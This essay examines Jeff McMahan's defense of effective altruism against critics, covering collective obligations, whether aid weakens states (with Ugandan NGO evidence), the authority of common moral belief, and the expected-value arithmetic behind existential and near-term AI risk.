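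Crary is probably right that an outsider could misjudge such a group. A member of one of the churches might notice people talking differently about food long before meat sales change. But that is still knowledge of the group's effects, and a donor could use it. Crary also makes causal claims herself. She warns that welfare improvements may help to perpetuate factory farming, and says that only interventions informed by an understanding of its economic and political causes can be "more than accidentally effective". If she can make such judgments, political effects can be compared at least roughly. Her argument is a good reason for evaluators to consult different people, but they would still need to ask about effects.

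### Doing the most good together

Another response to McMahan's remark that he is neither a community nor a state is that a group can have obligations of its own, as Dietz (2019) argues in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*. In his example, you and I each choose between giving to GiveDirectly, which transfers cash to extremely poor people, and giving to a group that lobbies against immigration restrictions. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The lobbying succeeds only if we both give to it, but then it lifts millions out of poverty.

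If we both choose GiveDirectly, each of us does the most good we can given what the other does, since one gift to the lobbyists would achieve nothing. We have both followed effective altruism's advice, yet millions remain poor. Dietz concludes that the advice is "incomplete" but not mistaken. We need to ask what we should do together as well as what each of us should do. The answers need not conflict, because when a group produces the best outcome it can, no member could have produced a better one by acting differently. Dietz suggests that effective altruists use "team reasoning", in which each person works out the best plan for the group and does her part if she expects the others to do theirs.

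In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019), Broi finds this argument less promising than it looks and proposes another version. Chappell describes that version as the charge that effective altruists are biased against causes with increasing returns, where later donations do more good than earlier ones. Dietz's lobbying group is an extreme case, since the first gift does nothing and the second helps millions. Chappell thinks effective altruists disagree about particular causes rather than being biased, and expects large funders would pay for a campaign if they had compelling evidence that it would work.

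The problem is most serious for small donors, because a funder who can pay for the whole campaign has nobody to coordinate with. Dietz admits that he does not know whether effective altruists have ever faced it. When he wrote, members of Giving What We Can had donated about $25 million. He considers whether they should have spent it opposing Brexit or Donald Trump in 2016, but notes that Hillary Clinton lost despite outspending Trump by about $370 million. Still, MacAskill told a conference in 2017 that the movement should ask how "we", and not just "I", can do the most good. Effective altruists share organizations and can make plans together at conferences. McMahan is right that each of them controls only her own actions, but she can also try to persuade the others.

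### When aid weakens the state

McMahan finds some economic criticisms forceful, and for these he cites an article by Emily Clough on the movement's "blind spot" and Angus Deaton's book *The Great Escape*. In his summary, charities have sometimes undermined work that states could do more effectively. They can also relieve popular discontent enough to keep a dictator secure. And when outsiders pay for what a government should provide, the government can spend its own money on weapons and soldiers.

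These concessions complicate his comparison with the doctor. A doctor whose work helps to prolong the war cannot simply leave its causes to others, because his work has become one of those causes. McMahan says effective altruists should not ignore such claims, but he doesn't say how they should change their giving.

Larry Temkin, a philosopher who had helped to launch two chapters of Giving What We Can, develops the problem further in *Being Good in a World of Need* (2019). He draws on Deaton, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2015. Deaton compared how much aid poor countries had received with how they had developed and found no overall benefit. He thinks this is because lasting progress requires a government that responds to its citizens. People who pay taxes expect something in return, but a government that relies on aid needs their taxes less and can blame the aid groups when services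 fail. Deaton writes that "aid compromises institutions, it contaminates local politics, and it undermines democracy". He accepts that aid has also done much direct good, and that some programs, such as early vaccination campaigns against smallpox and polio, may have been worthwhile. Temkin also worries that aid groups, which pay better than poor governments, may hire the nurses, teachers and engineers on whom public services depend.

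Temkin doubts that it is enough to support only charities that do more good than harm, because donations that each do more good than harm might together do more harm than good. In his example, Uhuru sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer severe brain damage. If she keeps it on, its battery will very slightly pollute the water that a million people drink. Temkin thinks it is generally better to spread a burden thinly over many people than to concentrate a smaller one on a few, so Uhuru should dive in at once. But if 30,000 others do the same for other children, the combined pollution may be worse than the brain damage they prevented. Likewise, a single donation might save a life and weaken a government imperceptibly, while many such donations together weaken it badly.

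Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* (2019), attack Temkin's principle about spreading burdens. Imagine ten people whose levels of well-being run from 1 to 10. A change would raise each of the first nine by 2 and drop the tenth from 10 to 2, so the levels would then run from 2 to 11. The level at every rank, from worst-off to best-off, would be 1 higher than before. Anyone who does not care who occupies which rank should welcome the change. Temkin's principle counts against it, because one person loses 8 so that the others can gain only 2 each. Clark and Pummer conclude that Temkin's dilemma does not arise for effective altruists, since they aim to be impartial in this way.

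They seem right about the dilemma, but the practical worry remains. Suppose the brain damage counts as a burden of 10,000 and the pollution from one battery as a burden of 1 for each of the million drinkers. Someone who only adds up burdens will find the pollution a hundred times worse, even if Uhuru is the only rescuer. By the same reasoning, an impartial donor must count against every gift its share of the damage to government, however thinly that damage is spread. Clark and Pummer agree that such harmful side effects are extremely relevant.

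Temkin also has doubts about Deaton's advice. Bad governments already exist where the need is greatest, and withholding aid will not make them disappear. It might eventually force some of them to improve, and the benefits to later generations might outweigh the suffering in the meantime. Temkin notes that effective altruists would then have to endorse withholding aid, while a decent person might still refuse to sacrifice the people who need help now. The ordinary moral feeling that Srinivasan defends would in this case favor charity, even though the impersonal calculation would favor institutional reform. Temkin admits that he offers no empirical evidence for his worries. Picchio, reviewing the 2022 book that grew out of the article, notes that Temkin still gives no decisive verdict on aid.

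### Evidence from Uganda

Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020) have since tested one of these worries directly. In *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, they studied a large aid organization that offered basic health care in rural villages. In 2010 it entered 66 villages chosen at random from 127. The government already had a volunteer health worker in 73 of the 127. The organization recruited people similar to these volunteers, who earned about $19 a month from commissions on products such as soap.

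In villages that had no government health worker, the share of households receiving care had risen by 31 percentage points after two and a half years, and infant deaths had fallen by about 84 per 1,000 births, from about 117. But the local school had become 5 percentage points less likely to have opened at all in the previous week. The researchers suspect that the organization had hired some teachers part-time, though they had no data on teachers.

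Where the government already had a health worker, the organization hired that person about half the time, and the share of households receiving care from anyone fell by 14 percentage points. Infant deaths rose by about 64 per 1,000 births in villages where it hired the government's worker and fell by about 39 where it hired someone else. This comparison is less reliable because the organization did not choose whom to hire at random. A likely explanation is that workers earned commissions for sales but nothing for health visits. Other studies suggest that the organization's workers spent three to five hours a week on free care, compared with about ten for government volunteers.

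These findings confirm Temkin's worry about staff more than Deaton's about democracy. They also suggest remedies, such as paying workers for health visits or coordinating with the government before hiring. The published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian 2025), reports that the organization complemented government care where skilled workers were relatively plentiful. A charity that hands out cash or bed nets may need fewer skilled local staff, so donors cannot assume it does the same damage, but they have good reason to ask whom it hires.

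The findings in *The Political Economy of NGO Service Provision* (2022) are less favorable to Deaton's political claim. The paper reports on a randomized health program in Uganda that ran alongside a similar government one. People with access to the program came to prefer aid organizations to the government as providers, but their political engagement and their view of the government's legitimacy did not change. They gave the incumbent president credit for the program. This gives some support to McMahan's fear that aid props up rulers, although getting credit for a health program is very different from using aid to sustain a dictatorship.

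Neither experiment shows what happens when donors withdraw. Uganda has recently signed a $2.3 billion health agreement with the United States that changes how donor-funded programs operate. In The New Humanitarian's *We are going to die*, health workers, activists and patients describe disruption to HIV services and to care after abortions. Such reports illustrate the immediate suffering that troubled Temkin, but they do not refute Deaton's claim about the long run. It would take years to learn whether the government replaces the lost services, and whether Ugandans hold it responsible if it doesn't.

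## Common moral belief and the argument about AI risk

### Can an argument overturn common belief?

McMahan and his critics also disagree about how far to trust a philosophical argument that conflicts with what most people believe. Gray objects that Singer's view "requires some radical departures from common moral beliefs", and observes that few people think of an ethical life in terms of maximizing the good they do. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan replies that this is true but largely irrelevant to whether morality demands that we do the most good. Srinivasan complains that philosophers tend to "slip from sense into seeming absurdity". McMahan takes her to think that no argument could overthrow our everyday beliefs.

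Srinivasan describes MacAskill's ideal of impersonal decision-making and says that we would have to reimagine kindness, dignity and responsibility before they could pass its test. McMahan quotes her remark that this is not our everyday sense of the ethical life, but leaves out what follows. She asks, "But why think this is the right way round?" and suggests that the impersonal standpoint may be what fails. She is asking whether we should test everyday morality against the impersonal standpoint or the reverse, and she doesn't claim that everyday belief should always take precedence.

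McMahan draws partly on his own experience to defend departing from common moral beliefs. He has found them "often confused and inconsistent", and the common-sense view of any issue rather shallow when he considers it carefully. (The draft of *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* on his website says only that one can always go deeper.) He agrees with Parfit that people have only recently begun to study morality without deferring to ancient religious texts. He also points out that people ridiculed the early abolitionists, suffragists, vegetarians and opponents of vivisection. Future generations may look back on affluent people who let distant strangers die much as we look back on slave drivers, who also acted as most people around them thought permissible.

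The history shows that a view can be widely ridiculed and still be right, so unpopularity doesn't prove that a view is wrong. But this gives us no reason to think that effective altruists are right. We remember the abolitionists because they won, and have forgotten most of the people who were ridiculed with good reason. Gray has his own example in Comte's church of positivism, but we can't infer from either example how often ridiculed views turn out to be true. The youth of secular ethics doesn't settle the question either, since a young subject will probably make many mistakes of its own.

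McMahan's low opinion of common belief is also hard to reconcile with the arguments he defends. Singer relies on the common belief that one must save the drowning child, and Unger on the common belief that the driver must help the wounded man. McMahan can answer that some common beliefs survive scrutiny better than others. But we can't decide which ones to give up by consistency alone. Suppose you believe that you must save the child, that nothing morally important distinguishes the child from a stranger whose life your money could save, and that you may spend the money on luxuries. These beliefs conflict. Singer gives up the belief about luxuries, but someone who is surer of that belief than of the second could give up the second and be just as consistent.

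McMahan is more cautious about a shocking conclusion when someone else draws it. *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (McMahan 2024) replies to Christopher Belshaw, who holds that if we think only of babies themselves, we shouldn't create them and should end the lives of those we have created. McMahan thinks no one should accept a claim about killing as hard to believe as Belshaw's without "a highly convincing argument." This is a sensible standard, and Srinivasan could accept it.

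Srinivasan's example of absurdity, the call for the extermination of wild carnivores, may refer to McMahan's "The Meat Eaters". McMahan starts from the ordinary belief that animal suffering is bad, and notes that predators cause a great deal of it. He thinks we would have a reason to let carnivorous species die out gradually, or to alter them so that their descendants ate plants, if we could do so without an ecological disaster that did more harm. He grants that with our present knowledge any attempt would probably backfire. If Srinivasan had this article in mind, "extermination" is unfair. But someone who finds even the conditional claim absurd may reasonably reconsider whether suffering in the wild gives us the same reasons as suffering we cause.

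### The calculation in Srinivasan's review

The argument about existential risk that gives Srinivasan's review its title is a harder test, because the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody can check. She takes the figures from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who popularized the idea of existential risk. He estimates that 10⁵² people might live in the future if we master interstellar travel and learn to upload human minds to computers. Suppose this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and that someone can reduce the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point. The expected number of lives saved is

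10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹⁸ × 10⁻² = 10³⁰.

Srinivasan gives the value as a hundred billion times that of saving a billion people, or 10²⁰ lives. The inputs imply a figure ten billion times larger. The discrepancy does not affect the argument, since even 10²⁰ is more than ten billion times the number of people now alive.

Bostrom also gives a more conservative version of the argument, which ignores space colonization and digital minds and counts 10¹⁶ lives. On this count, reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point saves a hundred million lives in expectation. The argument still depends on humanity lasting a very long time. Thorstad quotes this version in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* before arguing that such estimates are inflated.

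Suppose, for illustration, that ten billion people are born every century and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of dying out in each. If we survive this century, we can expect about nine more, or 90 billion future people. The same small reduction in this century's risk would then save about 900 of them in expectation. People who think humanity is in great danger have to explain why the danger will later fall, because otherwise surviving this century is worth much less than it is on Bostrom's figures.

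Srinivasan objects that, by this reasoning, an extremely remote chance of preventing a hypothetical catastrophe is better than helping "actual living people". Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, calls a similar conclusion fanatical, since it could permit us to make everyone now alive much worse off for the tiniest chance that humanity survives forever. One can accept every figure in the calculation and still reject the rule of multiplying them. But we can't ignore all small probabilities. A seat belt is very unlikely to save your life on any one drive, but it is still worth wearing. A chance of one in 10²⁰ seems different, though it is hard to say at what probability the difference begins.

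She worries less about the model's failure to guide radical politics than about how people can use it to tell themselves "exactly what we want to hear". Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who made fortunes in technology, were major funders of research on existential risk, and she asks who wouldn't want to believe that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance. The donors' motives have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but they matter here because the calculation does nothing to stop people from reaching the conclusion they want. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the result depends on whether a grant lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ or raises it by the same amount. Nobody can observe which it does, so people will tend to settle the question in favor of what they already wanted to do.

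Srinivasan describes the remedy carelessly, however. She writes that effective altruists want to invest more in AI research, and that their humanitarian logic therefore leads to spending more money on computers. Research on preventing AI from causing a catastrophe differs from research on making it more powerful, though people have found it hard to separate the two. Within months of her review, for example, Musk helped to found OpenAI, which set out to build advanced AI itself in order to make the technology benefit humanity.

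### Do McMahan's replies apply to AI?

McMahan answers neither of these objections. He quotes Srinivasan's review repeatedly but never mentions existential risk or AI. His complaint about the critics assumes that they all share effective altruists' goal of relieving poverty and disease. Srinivasan does share that goal, but she plainly doubts that preventing a robot apocalypse should come before it, so the disagreement is about which goal should come first rather than about means. McMahan grants in the Oxford text that the goals of utilitarian members may shift, but he doesn't ask whether a shift toward existential risk would be justified.

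Some of McMahan's arguments also apply to AI risk. If ridicule doesn't refute a duty to give to the poor, it doesn't refute concern about AI either. His division of moral labor could also include people who work on preventing catastrophes. And Singer's principle that we ought to prevent very bad things when doing so requires little sacrifice applies directly to a danger that threatens people alive today.

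Bostrom's conclusion is much harder to reach from the pond example. The child in the pond exists, and the passer-by is almost certain to save him. Bostrom's conclusion also requires that it is very bad if possible people never come to exist, and that a minute chance of preventing an enormous loss can matter more than a certain rescue. Many people who would wade into the pond reject both claims. McMahan can say that giving to the poor doesn't depend on utilitarianism, but he would need a separate argument to say the same about Bostrom's conclusion.

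McMahan's reply to the institutional critique also counts against work on AI risk. He favored direct aid partly because someone who tries to change institutions may have a substantially lower chance of making a difference. Someone who tries to prevent human extinction may have an even lower chance. An effective altruist can answer that the higher stakes make up for the lower odds, but Srinivasan's anti-capitalist revolutionary can give the same answer.

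### McMahan on extinction

McMahan has been writing about human extinction since the 1980s. AI does not come up in the work discussed below, and no title up to 2019 in the publication list on the University of Oxford's *Jeff McMahan* page mentions it, so attributing any view about AI risk to him would be a mistake. But he has thought hard about the moral premise that Bostrom needs.

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) considers whether the United States should give up nuclear weapons even if this made Soviet domination more likely. He argues that it is "of the utmost moral importance" to ensure that future generations exist. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a person whose life would be utterly wretched, and the best explanation seems to be that this would be bad for that person. If so, creating someone with a good life is good for that person,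 and if we have a reason to benefit people, we have a reason to create people who would have good lives.

A natural objection is that if we don't create a happy person, this is worse for nobody. McMahan answers with the example of a policy that brings small benefits now but greatly lowers the quality of life in the distant future. The policy would also change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people living in the worse conditions would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the policy is not worse for any of them, yet it still seems wrong.

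This argument differs from Bostrom's. McMahan relied on a "significant probability" of nuclear war, perhaps within 30 years, and admitted that his case would be weaker if the probability were very low. He also denied that the number of lives fully explains why extinction would be terrible. If we could settle a second planet and so double the number of future people, leaving it empty would deny life to about as many people as extinction would, yet extinction seems far worse. McMahan thought this was because extinction would also end the development of human culture and take much of the meaning from the lives of the last generation. Most of Bostrom's 10⁵² people would exist only if we spread through space, so failing to create them is more like leaving the second planet empty than like ending humanity.

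In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2012) asked whether the reason to create people could ever outweigh the reason to save people who already exist. In his reply to Belshaw, he holds that the reason to benefit someone by creating her is weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who will exist anyway, because only the second person would be worse off without it. But on Bostrom's numbers, the reason to create future people could still outweigh the reason to save present people. Even if creating a life counted for only a billionth as much as saving one, 10³⁰ expected lives would count for as much as saving 10²¹ people. McMahan does not always side with those who stress our duties to the future. He reaches the "disconcerting conclusion" that climate change gives us a reason to protect future people that is to some extent weaker than many assume (McMahan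 2021).

McMahan's recent work gives the number of possible future lives a larger role than it had in his work in 1986. In the abstract for a lecture at the University of Illinois, *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (2025), he writes that if extinction would be as bad as many of us think, the main explanation must be the vast number of good lives that could have followed. According to Roberts, McMahan supports this with a case from Jonathan Glover, in which a pill makes everyone alive better off but leaves them all infertile. If it would be bad if everyone took the pill, the reason must involve the people who would then never exist.

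Roberts agrees that these possible people matter but denies that their never existing makes the outcome worse. On her view, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it. Parents, for example, must treat their children well but had no obligation to have them. McMahan challenges views of this kind with another distant planet, which we could populate with a great many happy people and, inevitably, some miserable ones. If only the misery counted, populating the planet would be wrong, which seems false. Roberts replies that populating it is permissible because each possible inhabitant would have an excellent chance of a good life. Her reply works for this case, but she also has to say that extinction would be no worse than survival if it left existing people no worse off. Many people will find that harder to accept than anything McMahan asks them to believe.

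McMahan's unpublished paper ends with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is "weaker than many of us believe it is". If it is strong, it will support "a duty to have children far more often" than most of us would accept. The dilemma illustrates the confusion McMahan finds in common belief. Chappell's middle view is that the reasons to add good lives are individually weak but can add up when enough is at stake. A couple would then have only a weak reason to have a child, while humanity would have a very strong reason to survive. This is an attractive way out, but if weak reasons can add up without limit, Bostrom's 10⁵² lives will again outweigh everything else.

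### The argument from near-term danger

An effective altruist can now defend work on AI without these numbers. In 2015 Srinivasan listed cost-effective philanthropy, global poverty and career choice as the issues closest to MacAskill's heart, although MacAskill had attended seminars on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* a few years earlier. He later wrote *What We Owe the Future*, a defense of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, Mounk interviewed him about the case for effective altruism and whether AI is a risk to humanity. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says that he takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, with a very rapid increase in AI capabilities soon afterwards, and concludes that AI is "the really big thing to focus on."

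If the danger is that close, it threatens people alive today. At MacAskill's 2015 price of $3,400 per life, $340,000 spent on bed nets would save 100 people. Suppose the same sum spent on AI safety would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone by one in ten million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 800 lives in expectation. If it reduced the chance by only one in a billion, it would save eight, and the bed nets would be the better choice.

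Srinivasan's complaint about neglecting actual living people does not apply to this argument. Her worry about wishful thinking still does, because nobody can measure how much a single grant affects the risk, and people who work in AI may still like to think that their field matters most. But we can learn within a few years that a forecast of human-level AI was wrong, whereas no one will ever be able to check the figure of 10⁵². AI has also advanced so fast since 2015 that the risk is much harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

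In "The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism" (2023), Crary extends her earlier criticism of effective altruism to longtermism. She argues that longtermism draws attention away from the social and economic arrangements that cause suffering and environmental destruction now. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's calculation, which can make almost any present injustice look negligible, but it is less damaging to the argument from near-term danger. If companies are competing to build systems that could kill people now alive, the danger has economic and political causes, and laws to restrain those companies would be the kind of institutional reform that the critics accused effective altruists of neglecting.
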